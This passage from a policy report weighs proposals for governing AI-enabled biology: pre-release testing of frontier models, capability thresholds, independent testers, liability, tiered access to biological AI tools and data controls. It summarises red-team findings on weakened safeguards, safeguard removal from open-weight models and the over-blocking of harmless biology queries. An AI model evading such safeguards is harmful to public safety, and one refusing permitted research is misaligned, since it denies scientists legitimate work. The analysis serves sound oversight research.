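Some exercises on other subjects have involved more of the people who would have to respond. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members during an AI-enabled cyberattack. *WHO Conducts Exercise Simulating a New Pandemic* (Radio Algérie, 2026) reports that 26 countries used their own emergency structures in a two-day WHO pandemic exercise in April 2026. An organiser has much less control over the lessons when 600 experts are taking part.

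For an exercise on AI and biology, a reader of the after-action report can ask:

- Could the players' decisions have changed the ending?
- Did the people who hold the relevant powers take part, including officials and staff of AI companies?
- Did the organisers run the scenario more than once, with different players?
- Does the report separate figures taken from real outbreaks from those the organisers made up?
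- Does it show how many players supported each option, and what the minority thought?
- Did the players approve the recommendations? If not, does each one follow from something they said?
- Do the recommendations benefit the organiser or the sponsor?
- Did anything happen that the organisers did not expect?

NTI's report on its Munich exercise is transparent. It identifies the invented assumptions, names the players and sponsor, and makes clear whose recommendations it contains. The exercise itself was poorly designed, because the ending was fixed, only one serving official played, and it was run only once.

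The public record of AI exercises is too thin for much comparison. The main published examples are the 2024 exercise, NTI's exercise and the RAND series, although governments may have run others in private. FP Analytics does not name its 24 players, and NTI describes how participants rated each option but gives no counts. Publishing anonymous votes would take convenors almost no effort and would let a minister see whether "most participants" meant eight out of 14 people or 13 out of 14.

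## Recommending safeguards for general-purpose AI models

Players in NTI's Munich exercise wanted an international forum to discuss which AI capabilities should trigger action. To recommend safeguards for general-purpose AI models, a forum has to be more specific and say which models need testing and how a bad result should affect their release. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security tried to do this at its meeting in Washington on 29 November 2023. By March 2025 it had made the tests much more specific, but it was asking the US government for less.

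### What Johns Hopkins recommended

The centre asked the 51 participants what new legal requirements the United States needed, beyond the White House's executive order of the previous month, to reduce the worst biological risks from large AI models. It also asked how best to hold the companies that develop and deploy those models accountable for protecting the public.

The meeting was not for attribution, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) announced the takeaways as solely its own views. Readers therefore can't tell whether OpenAI or the White House, which both sent people, supported any of the four recommendations that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published:

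1. Put pandemics first. Agencies should start with AI that could help someone, deliberately or by accident, create a highly transmissible pathogen. Weapons that cause mass casualties but do not spread also deserve attention, but a pandemic might be impossible to stop.
2. Bar release until testing is complete. The government should not permit a new or updated version of a highly capable model until testers have checked it for substantial pandemic risks and the company has adequately reduced any they find. Independent testers with biological expertise should take part. Companies should also have to report incidents, without admitting fault, and accept outside audits and government spot checks.
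3. Create a channel for sensitive findings. Companies, government and biosecurity experts need a lasting forum where they can share test results that are too dangerous to publish. The government should also tell companies which biological risks matter most.
4. Enact a liability standard. Congress should define how much care companies must take and make them liable if they fall short. Companies that act responsibly should get a "safe harbor", meaning some legal protection but not blanket immunity.

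These recommendations are easier to check than NTI's July 2025 statement, because whether a government bars untested models is a yes-or-no question. But what they would require depends largely on how "highly capable", "substantial" and "adequately" are defined. The centre acknowledged that the government still had to define which models the rules would cover. The agenda also included questions about how much risk was acceptable and whether companies should keep it "as low as is reasonably achievable", but the takeaways do not answer them.

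### Deciding what to test for

Seven months later, several of the centre's staff helped write *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield et al., 2024), a paper on what the tests should look for. The paper argued that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is too ambiguous and leaves too much out, since an accident in a well-meaning laboratory could also start a pandemic. It said testers should ask whether a model meaningfully increases the chance of large-scale harm, whatever the user intends.

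Pannu and colleagues also preferred to test models for capabilities rather than for help with particular pathogens. A list of pathogens omits new or altered ones, so a company that passes every test on it may overestimate how safe its model is, though such a list is easy to follow. Biologists had already spent years identifying the most dangerous kinds of experiment, such as those that help a pathogen escape immunity or infect a new host. Pannu and colleagues turned those categories into a list of AI capabilities to look for.

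They examined the practices of 12 AI developers and found that, as of March 2024, six had published nothing about how they assessed biological risks. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published the thresholds at which they would act.

That summer the centre brought together specialists in biology, AI and national security, who identified seven capabilities of greatest concern. Hopkins, Cicero and Inglesby (2025) explained in *Response to AI Action Plan Request for Comment* why a short list helps companies. A company told only to guard against "biosecurity risks" might run dozens of expensive tests for fear of breaking the rules. With a list of seven, it can concentrate on the worst outcomes and leave most biological research alone.

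In draft guidance, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, asked companies to record how each safeguard would reduce risk. The centre's staff noticed that companies had no good way of knowing which safeguards worked. Hanke, Hopkins and colleagues (2025), in *NIST AI 800-1 2pd, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, suggested giving some participants in human uplift trials a version of the model with safeguards and others a version without them, so that the trials would measure the safeguards as well as the model.

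They also wanted tests of whether a general-purpose model can help a non-expert use specialised biological AI tools. Such tests have become more urgent. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that AI agents may increasingly coordinate several of these tools, from planning an experiment to running it in an automated laboratory. Testing only the chatbot would miss much of that risk.

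### How the requests to government changed

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made more modest political requests as the tests became more precise. Its *Response to AISI’s RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024), written for the US AI Safety Institute and mainly about biological AI tools, called stopping a model's release the ultimate safeguard but did not suggest it as the default. In March 2025, the main requests from Hopkins and colleagues were government-developed tests that would lead to standards, investment in data and computing, continued screening of DNA orders, and training for specialists. These did not include a bar on release or a liability law.

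Hopkins and colleagues were addressing a new administration. President Trump had ordered a plan to sustain American dominance in AI, and they presented biosecurity testing as a way to win customers' trust. They pointed out that the American companies that screen DNA orders also lead their market. This is weak evidence that safety attracts customers, because large companies can more easily afford to screen. But the centre was probably right to ask for something the new administration might accept, since standards have to exist before any law can require companies to meet them.

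According to the centre, a bill it supported would have authorised between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year for the AI Safety Institute. The large 2025 laboratory trial cost more than that.

### Which models to test

Policymakers can identify risky models by the computing power used to train them or by what they can do, and the 2023 executive order did both. It set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences. Its capability-based definition, quoted in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), covers large models that could, for example, make it substantially easier for non-experts to build biological weapons.

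A company knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, so a computing threshold gives early warning. But it is a crude measure of danger. Better algorithms and chips let later developers reach the same capabilities with less computing, so in December 2024 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security recommended that the government revisit the threshold regularly. A capability threshold measures risk more directly, but nobody knows whether a model has crossed it until someone pays to test it.

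It works best to use computing power to determine which models need testing, and the test results to determine which safeguards they need. For biological tools, the centre also proposed examining a model if its developer claims that it has a dangerous capability or has trained it on highly sensitive data. Similar criteria would be useful for general-purpose models, because a small model can be dangerous too.

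Capability thresholds also become outdated. In early 2024, one of Anthropic's thresholds was a 25% gain in accuracy when non-experts answered advanced questions relevant to bioweapons with a model's help, compared with using Google alone. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on a difficult virology test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). When leading models all do far better than experts, a threshold based on such questions no longer helps in choosing between safeguards.

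Companies therefore have to revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an update to its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. But a company could raise a threshold just as a new model is about to cross it. Pannu and colleagues wanted developers to disclose the safeguards they would require before training and testing a model. A drafter could extend this to thresholds, requiring companies to announce and justify any change before they see the new model's results.

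### Required or voluntary tests

The case for voluntary testing is that the science changes quickly. If Congress had written the best tests of 2023 into law, companies might still be running them after they had become too easy for newer models. Voluntary testing can also start without waiting for a law.

A company that adopts safeguards voluntarily has to compete with companies that don't. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that Anthropic had blocked the conversations voluntarily and that no legal guardrails existed. A competitor could have decided not to look for such conversations. Panjabi likewise argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough.

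The best compromise is probably a law that requires testing and the reporting of results but leaves the content of the tests to guidance that officials can update. Harvard University's Belfer Center has proposed a similar system, in which the government would define the safety outcomes it wants and licensed private auditors would enforce them. INHR is more cautious, recommending only that governments consider mandates.

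### Who runs the tests

A company's own testers know the model best and can work on it throughout training, but their employer wants to release it. Outside testers are more independent, though they depend on the company for access.

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a good example of what outsiders can achieve. OpenAI gave SecureBio access on 26 October 2026, 22 days before releasing the model, and SecureBio delivered its first findings four days after getting access. In a high-risk test, an early version with one layer of protection switched off refused only about 2% of requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request.

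The model had refused those requests throughout when all of its safeguards were on, so the weakness would not have immediately exposed the public to harm. The second layer still matters because users sometimes get around the outer layer, and a company may switch it off for trusted customers.

SecureBio could report the problem, but OpenAI decided whether to fix it and when to release the model. The 2023 recommendation would have given the government that final decision.

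The government can't test every model itself, so Hopkins and colleagues suggested that it certify outside testers. A drafter should also consider who pays these testers, because those whom companies choose and pay have a reason to be lenient. This makes the government spot checks proposed in 2023 more important.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's reasoning about its Claude Mythos 5.1 model, found that the newest automated test for the company's higher biological threshold dated from May 2026. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and to have outsiders conduct their own risk assessments.

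### When testing creates a hazard

Tests of chatbots usually check whether they can pass on dangerous knowledge that experts already have. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned in September 2024 that testing a biological AI tool might produce a dangerous design that nobody had before. This difference matters less as chatbots learn to operate the tools.

Companies may also feel pressure to prove in a laboratory that a worrying answer is correct. Hanke and colleagues wanted NIST to clearly advise developers against making dangerous, transmissible agents for this purpose. They preferred proxy tests, which use a harmless microbe to measure a similar skill. Proxy tests give a less certain answer about the real danger, but this limitation is worth accepting because the testing is meant to prevent an outbreak.

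A forum that collects every company's worst findings would be a target for spies and criminals, so Hanke and colleagues also asked for proper cybersecurity. The centre's December 2024 response gave more detail on how the channel could work. Company staff would apply for security clearances and meet officials regularly, and the government could borrow methods it already uses to share warnings about cyberattacks. The channel would fill a gap left by the NTI and Concordia AI working group, which is limited to public information.

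Companies at the 2023 meeting also wanted help from the government. According to the centre, they said they were ready to work with officials but needed to know which risks to prioritise and how to judge whether their models posed them.

### A release decision, step by step

If a company plans to train a general-purpose model using 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, the model needs testing because it is above the computing threshold.

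Before training starts, the company publishes a rule that it will release Kestrel to the public only if a trial rules out an increase of 15 percentage points or more in people's success at a difficult biological task. Outside testers then recruit biology graduates and set them a planning task involving a harmless microbe. As Hanke and colleagues suggested, the testers compare versions of the model with and without safeguards. In each trial, 30% of the people with only web search succeed.

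| Version of Kestrel | People per group | Success with Kestrel | Increase over web search | 95% confidence interval | Does it pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without safeguards | 100 | 52% | 22 points | 9 to 35 points | No |
| With safeguards | 100 | 33% | 3 points | −10 to 16 points | No |
| With safeguards, new trial | 200 | 33% | 3 points | −6 to 12 points | Yes |

The second result is an average increase of 3 points, but the trial was too small to rule out an increase of 16, so the company has to pay for a larger trial before it can release the model. If the rule had considered only the average, the company could have passed with a trial too small to detect a serious problem.

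Testers also try to get around the safeguards and find wording that works. The company fixes the weakness, and the testers check the fix. The company can then sell Kestrel through its own service, while vetted researchers apply for a less restricted version. If the larger trial had failed, the company could have offered Kestrel only to vetted organisations or held it back.

The company still can't publish Kestrel's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who downloaded them could remove the safeguards, so the first row of the table is the relevant result for an open-weight release. The centre's December 2024 response cites a real case, an altered version of Meta's Llama 2 that was significantly more likely than the original to give information about biological weapons.

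The strongest objection to the whole process also concerns open-weight models. A US rule can stop an American company from publishing Kestrel, but a foreign developer might publish an equally capable model a few months later. The rule would still delay access to such a model, and the value of that delay depends on safeguards outside the model, which Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) calls "societal safeguards", such as controls on laboratory supplies.

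Large trials also take far longer than the roughly three weeks SecureBio had with GPT-6.2 Astra, so companies would have to rely on quicker tests for most releases.

### Liability and insurance

The centre's fourth recommendation would make companies pay for harm after it happens. The 2023 takeaways mention several versions. Under strict liability, a company would pay for a catastrophe even if it had been careful. Under joint and several liability, a victim could recover the full amount from any one of the companies responsible. The federal law could also override state laws and ordinary negligence claims, which would give companies one clear set of rules.

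These ideas are in tension because a safe harbour rewards a company for taking care, while strict liability makes it pay regardless. Congress could combine them, for example by capping the damages that a careful company owes, but the takeaways leave this open. Overriding state law is also risky because if the federal standard turned out to be weak, victims would have lost their other ways to sue.

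Liability returned to the debate in 2026. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues devoted an appendix to it in August, and in October NTI published an essay, *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*, that added insurance to the discussion. An insurer can influence careless companies well before anything goes wrong by charging them more or refusing to cover them unless they adopt certain safeguards.

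The essay also explains why responsibility would be hard to assign. An AI developer knows what its model can do, a researcher knows the purpose of the project, and a laboratory controls the experiment. Each might have acted reasonably given what they knew. An outbreak could also spread to several countries, making it unclear whose courts should hear the case. NTI wants biosecurity, insurance and legal specialists to work through these questions together before an incident occurs.

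Holding companies liable is sensible, but it can't replace testing. A company can lose no more than it owns, and an outbreak that caused $1 trillion in damage would bankrupt almost any company. Beyond that point, greater liability gives it no further reason to be careful. Insurers would also struggle to set a price, because they usually rely on records of past losses and there has been no known AI-enabled outbreak. Liability is likely to work better for smaller accidents.

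### What leading companies did in late 2026

Anthropic now divides access in roughly the way the Kestrel example suggests. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to all users. Organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme.

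The company has two biological thresholds. The first is whether a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the company already treats several Claude models as able to do so, according to *Review of the CB Risk Determination*. The second, which remains an open question, is whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

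OpenAI also uses more than one layer of protection. In its tests, SecureBio distinguishes the model's own refusals from separate programs, called classifiers, that block dangerous requests.

These safeguards hinder some ordinary scientific work. When Anthropic launched the first version of Fable in June 2026, it redirected queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards would catch some harmless requests, but said they were triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Most sessions have nothing to do with biology, so the rate for biologists could be much higher. Two months later, Anthropic cut its biology blocks by about 85% but still restricted areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

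SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular testing of released models on 542 prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most models' results stayed steady between early October and early November 2026, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A change that large means tests done before release soon go out of date.

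A drafter should ask companies to publish how often a model refuses hazardous requests and how often it answers harmless ones, before release and regularly afterwards. If companies had to report only refusals, a model that refused every biology question would get a perfect score.

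## Recommending managed access to biological AI tools

Many biological AI tools come from small university groups, which usually publish the model itself and so give up the control that a company keeps over its chatbot. For the riskier tools, NTI recommends managed access, in which a developer or host decides who can use a tool and in what form.

### Why built-in guardrails are not enough

NTI first looked for guardrails that developers could build into the tools themselves. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, interviewed more than 20 specialists and described four options. Developers could:

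- leave data on viruses and toxins out of training
- train the model to avoid dangerous designs
- screen what users enter or receive, and refuse some requests
- attach a signed record showing how a user made a design.

As with general-purpose models, open release undermines these guardrails. A user might remove a screening step by deleting a few lines of code, or retrain the model on the data its developers left out. Researchers are working on guardrails that can't be removed without breaking the model, but in 2024 these methods still needed development and testing.

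Many of the specialists also doubted that leaving data out of training would work at all. Developers want these models to do well on unfamiliar problems, so a model might infer what was left out. In one test, leaving broad groups of protein shapes out of a protein model's training data had little effect on how well the model handled those shapes.

Later evidence is more encouraging. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) cites two large models, ESM3 and Evo 2, that did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers excluded viral data. But some of the same researchers then trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, and its predictions about them improved. Leaving data out can therefore weaken a tool, but someone can reverse this if both the model and the missing data are public, which is a good reason to control at least one of them.

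The 2024 paper by Carter and colleagues proposed pilot projects, including a written framework for access to tools, another for access to newly generated data, and a shared platform to host tools. The two frameworks appeared within weeks of each other in early 2026, though a different group wrote the one on data.

### How NTI developed its framework

For *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), Carter and Butchello started with six case studies of organisations that had restricted, or were considering restricting, access to biological data or tools. They then interviewed 15 people, circulated a full draft and discussed it at an online workshop on 24 September 2025, but the final text is theirs alone.

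In the case studies, US national laboratories already had the computers, lawyers and staff to check users, while smaller organisations worried about hosting costs and legal fees. One small foundation gave datasets only to people who asked by email, most of whom it already knew, so it had never needed a formal check. Organisations of all sizes wanted better guidance on how to judge biological risk.

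### The four risk levels

Under the framework, who should get a tool depends on the tool's risk and the kind of access. A user with the full model has its code, training data and weights, and can change it or pass it on without anyone knowing. A user with access through an application programming interface (API) sends requests to a model that stays on the host's computers and gets back only the results.

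| Risk level | Example | Who can have the full model | Who can use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | A model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | A general model of proteins or genomes from across the living world, without laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | A model that designs versions of one common gene-therapy virus to evade existing immunity, and is unlikely to work for other viruses | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
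| 4, high | A model of high-risk pathogen genomes, validated with new laboratory data on how different variants behave | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason to use it |

Keeping a tool behind an API lowers the required check by one step, because the host can monitor use, keep the guardrails in place and cut off a suspicious user. Even counting requests can help, since an unusually high number might justify a closer look.

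Developers choose a level by comparing their tool with a list of possible misuses for eight kinds of tool. Carter and Butchello adapted this list from the Global Risk Index. Three things can raise the level: new experimental data, an ability to produce designs very different from anything in nature, and an ability to work across many organisms. Carter and Butchello would prefer a full assessment with biosecurity experts but accept that many developers cannot get one.

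This leaves a lot to the developer's judgment, with no scores or cut-offs, so a group that wants to release its tool openly could persuade itself that a lower level applies. A tool's level can also rise after release. Evo, the genome model that researchers used to design working viruses, resembles the level 2 example. But that kind of laboratory result could justify a higher level, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Before publishing a general model, developers should therefore consider what later experiments might show, even if the model seems low-risk at the time.

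Licences provide some further protection. They may deter a careless scientist, but they will not stop someone planning an attack. At level 2, a user may share the model only with other identifiable, legitimate users. At levels 3 and 4, the licence should forbid sharing, and Carter and Butchello suggest asking for a real signature instead of a click.

### The identity checks

Each standard adds to the checks before it.

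| Standard | What the host checks | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone | Nothing | Level 1; level 2 through an API |
| Identifiable, legitimate user | The email address or phone number, and a link to an institution or group with a legitimate interest. Evidence can include an institutional address, membership of a relevant group, a reasonable explanation or, for an unfamiliar institution, its website. | Full model at level 2; API at level 3 |
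| The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identity, by phone, video call or government document. Place in the scientific community, from publications, conferences, the employer's work or a reasonable explanation. Completion of training on misuse, if a course exists. | Full model at level 3; API at level 4 |
| The same, with a specific project | Project plans, from grant documents, evidence of institutional support or a colleague who knows about the work | Full model at level 4 |

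Carter and Butchello borrowed much of this from companies that make synthetic DNA. When an order resembles a pathogen or toxin, those companies often go further and ask for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer. Lighter checks make sense for software, because a design cannot infect anyone until somebody makes it. Tools that also control laboratory robots may need more oversight.

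### Two researchers, one tool

Suppose a university group has built the level 3 model in the table. It could help patients whose immune systems would otherwise destroy a gene therapy before it worked. Two researchers want to use it, one at a major university and one at a small laboratory with no institutional email address.

Both researchers request access through the API. The first registers with a university address, and software could approve the request within minutes. The second fails that automated check, so the host's staff must look at the laboratory's website, ask about the researcher's role there, or confirm membership of a scientific group. If this review is satisfactory, the second researcher gets the same access as the first.

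Later, both ask to download the full model. Each now has to prove their identity in a call or with a government document and explain why they need the download. The university researcher can point to a list of publications, while the other might offer only a conference talk or an explanation of why they have no publications yet. Neither has to show grant documents, which the framework requires only at level 4. Both sign a licence that forbids sharing.

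In principle, both researchers get the same access, but the second researcher's access depends on someone having the time to read an unusual application and being willing to accept a "reasonable explanation". Carter and Butchello leave the final decision to the host's good faith, so two hosts could reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

A host could narrow this gap by counting several months of normal API use as evidence of legitimacy. The second researcher may not need the download, because some APIs let users adapt a model with their own data without seeing its weights.

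### Asking institutions to vouch for users

NTI's framework makes the host responsible for checking each user. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose giving much of that work to universities and other research institutions. They model their proposal on "know your customer" rules, which require banks to verify their customers and watch for suspicious transactions. They argue that nobody can yet reliably tell from a biological design whether it is dangerous, so it is better to check whether the user is trustworthy.

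Their system has three tiers, which all operate together:

1. A researcher applies through an institution, which confirms the person's identity and purpose. The host decides which institutions to trust and sets a higher bar for riskier tools.
2. Software compares the model's outputs with known pathogens and dangerous functions. A match leads to a human review and does not automatically block the user.
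3. The host looks for patterns over time that do not fit the researcher's stated purpose.

For example, a flu vaccine researcher may have good reason to produce designs that resemble viral proteins, so a reviewer would let the work continue. The same designs would be suspicious if they came from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria, the parts of cells that produce energy.

This arrangement would suit a small developer that cannot check hundreds of users. It would also give institutions a strong reason to be careful, because a host could cut off an entire university that repeatedly vouched for the wrong people. But the same threat could make universities reluctant to vouch for anyone unusual. The researcher at the small laboratory would probably need a larger institution to sponsor them, which is a higher barrier than NTI's.

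Feldman and colleagues also want hosts to share lists of users they have removed, so that a banned user cannot move to another tool. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to each host, which is a serious gap because one host's mistake could shut a scientist out of much of the field. They would also exclude anyone on certain US government lists, such as the Commerce Department's Entity List. An international forum with Chinese members might find that hard to endorse.

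They acknowledge that a government could set up a fake research institution to get access. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes an analysis that similarly concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but governments mostly have to be deterred. Identity checks are therefore mainly a defence against individuals and small groups.

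### Controlling the data instead

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) proposes that governments restrict a small share of the data that developers use to train these tools. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond. A related workshop paper by Bloomfield and colleagues sets out possible controls for each level.

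| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | No restrictions |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with records of use and limits on how much a user can take |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics among animals | Accredited identity and physical security keys |
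| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approval of the intended use, and work inside a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural ones | Screening in advance and the closest monitoring |

In a secure environment of this kind, scientists run their code where the data is stored and take away only results that someone has checked. England's OpenSAFELY system already works this way for health records. For the most hazardous data, the host would also stop users from taking away the weights of any model they trained there.

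The rules would apply only to new data, because existing data is already public. An independent US board would write them, and they would cover privately funded scientists as well as those with government grants. Scientists would be guaranteed a decision by a set deadline and the right to appeal it.

Controlling data has a big advantage over controlling tools because good laboratory data is expensive and takes expertise to produce, while computing and coding skills are widely available. If the most sensitive data were secure, developers could also release more models openly, because a malicious user would have less data to retrain them with.

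The weak point of the levels is the assumption that laboratory measurements of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some models do well with sequences only, citing the viruses designed with Evo. If that becomes common, they would have to revise the levels.

Support for the proposal may also be narrower than reported. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) said that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. The workshop paper says they endorsed data controls in general, at a conference marking 50 years since scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss the safety of genetic engineering. A scientist can support such controls without agreeing to the proposal's five levels.

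RAND's August 2026 report includes tiered access in a wider plan. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes nine measures to manage access to information, disrupt access to materials, detect misuse and deter attacks. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, told Owens that she wanted ambitious projects to produce data for curing diseases, but wanted only legitimate scientists to have access to the parts most open to misuse. She was less worried about drug companies, which already guard their data, than about open tools and data from universities and research institutes.

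These proposals fit together well, but they are not independent. Four of the nine people who wrote the workshop paper on data levels also contributed to NTI's framework, and two of those four work for RAND or RAND Europe. A government should therefore not count agreement among NTI, RAND and the *Science* proposal as three separate expert judgments.

A forum could combine the best parts of these approaches, using NTI's levels to decide which tools need protection. Institutions could vouch for most users, as long as hosts kept a way for everyone else to apply directly. Data levels would cover new virus research, which may be the hardest gap for an attacker to fill.

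### Open science

Sharing tools openly lets reviewers check the work, lets other groups reproduce it, and keeps the tool available after its creators move on. When *Nature* published the paper on Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 in 2024 without requiring the company to release the code, many scientists objected. The company then promised to release more of the model.

Restricted tools can also be hard to publish. One national laboratory in NTI's case studies kept a detailed epidemic model closed and found that few journals would accept papers based on it. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees says that such committees took years to start rewarding open software, and that most would not yet give similar credit for a managed release.

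Carter and Butchello would, reasonably, treat peer review and reproducibility as legitimate reasons for access whenever possible. A journal could arrange for reviewers to get the full model even at level 4. Scientists already accept some restrictions, such as registering with an institutional address to use GISAID, a large database of virus genomes. But NTI cannot change promotion rules by itself. Until universities and journals reward managed release, following the framework could hurt a young scientist's career prospects.

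Data controls could also delay research during an outbreak. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), the same academic notes that scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Early studies of how the virus entered cells and escaped antibodies could have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. The *Science* proposal would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak, but a panel might not have met until people knew how serious the virus was.

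An automatic exemption would work better. Restrictions could lapse as soon as a named health agency reported human cases of a new virus, and the panel could decide later whether to restore them for unpublished data. This would sometimes release data that should have stayed protected, but even a few weeks' delay at the start of a pandemic could lead to many deaths.

### Poorer institutions

Checks on legitimacy tend to favour people at rich, well-known institutions. Several of Carter and Butchello's interviewees wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a human to make the decisions. Some scientists may also not want to identify themselves, because they fear that their research interests could make them targets for funding cuts or intimidation.

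Carter and Butchello reply that an open tool is not necessarily accessible, because a laboratory without powerful computers or a skilled programmer may be unable to run a model it has downloaded. A free, well-designed API could be much more useful to such a laboratory. This argument is strong, but it depends on the API being free and on the host keeping it running.

The framework would be more convincing on this point if more of its likely users had helped write it. All 30 contributors it names are listed under organisations based in the United States or Europe. The Forum's members from the Global South could test the checks on real applicants.

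Hosts should also publish how many applicants they reject, by country and type of institution. They could adopt the deadlines and appeals that Bloomfield and colleagues recommend for data, because a promise of fair treatment is hard to assess without them.

### Small developers

A university group often has no money for a tool once the project ends. Releasing the tool openly costs little and lets others keep using it. Providing access through an API requires computers, maintenance and someone to check users, and a popular tool costs more to run. Even a simple registration system can be hard to maintain for a group whose students leave every few years.

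NTI therefore asks funders to provide free or cheap computing to developers who manage access properly, and to pay for new platforms where necessary. A shared platform could handle licences, monitoring and identity checks for many tools. It could also attract users by letting them compare similar tools. But it would be expensive, and if the US government ran it, some foreign scientists might be unable or unwilling to take part.

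When the framework came out in January 2026, NTI said it would explore building a platform with technical partners. A month later, Yassif, a senior adviser to NTI and co-author of the 2024 paper, described developing a platform and defining risk tiers more clearly as next steps. The platform matters more than further detail in the framework, because most small developers cannot follow the recommendations for level 3 and 4 tools without help.

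### Models that are already public

Feldman and colleagues accept that open models bypass their system completely. The other proposals would not restrict access to open models either. An open competitor can also soon catch up with a restricted tool, as Boltz-1 did with AlphaFold 3.

AI agents could make the problem worse. The Frontier Model Forum warns that they may help users find alternatives to a restricted tool or restore abilities that its developers removed. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could already handle the first steps of using biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a person needs. The skill required to use some open tools has probably protected them from misuse, and that protection is weakening.

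Managed access is still worthwhile for new tools that depend on data nobody else has. A competitor can quickly copy a published method but cannot easily repeat years of laboratory measurements. Restrictions are much less useful for a tool whose code and training data are both public. The developer of such a tool should spend its limited money elsewhere, unless most people cannot afford the computing power needed to train the model.

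### Who has adopted it

Carter and Butchello name three examples of tiered access:

- AlphaFold 3. Anyone can use a version on Google DeepMind's server. People with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation can download the weights.
- ESM3. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the model through an API and has openly released a smaller version for academic research.
- Data and tools from a Microsoft study of DNA screening. Microsoft and IBBIS set up tiers of access because some of the material could help people get around the screening.

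Only the third example is a clear case of managing access for biosecurity, because Google DeepMind and EvolutionaryScale also had commercial reasons. Limiting downloads to non-commercial users works well for keeping a model from competitors but less well against a malicious student. AlphaFold 3 became more open over time, partly because scientists complained. These examples show that tiered access is practical for a company, but not that it reduces risk or that a university group could afford it.

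Other organisations are moving towards managed access. CEPI has committed to building a platform that gives broad and fair access to its biological AI tools. Managed access is also becoming an issue for companies that make general-purpose models. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs. According to Owens, the company does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model.

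Very few of the more than 1,000 biological AI tools have adopted managed access, but most of them probably need no restrictions. A fairer measure would be how many of the 13 tools that the Global Risk Index rated Red have any access controls. NTI or RAND could publish that number every year, along with each tool's controls.

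## Recommending how to screen AI-designed DNA orders

NTI, INHR and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security all recommend screening DNA orders because it can be applied whichever tool produced the design, including public tools that managed access cannot restrict. But companies built their checks to recognise known threats, and AI-designed sequences may not resemble them.

### What happens to an order

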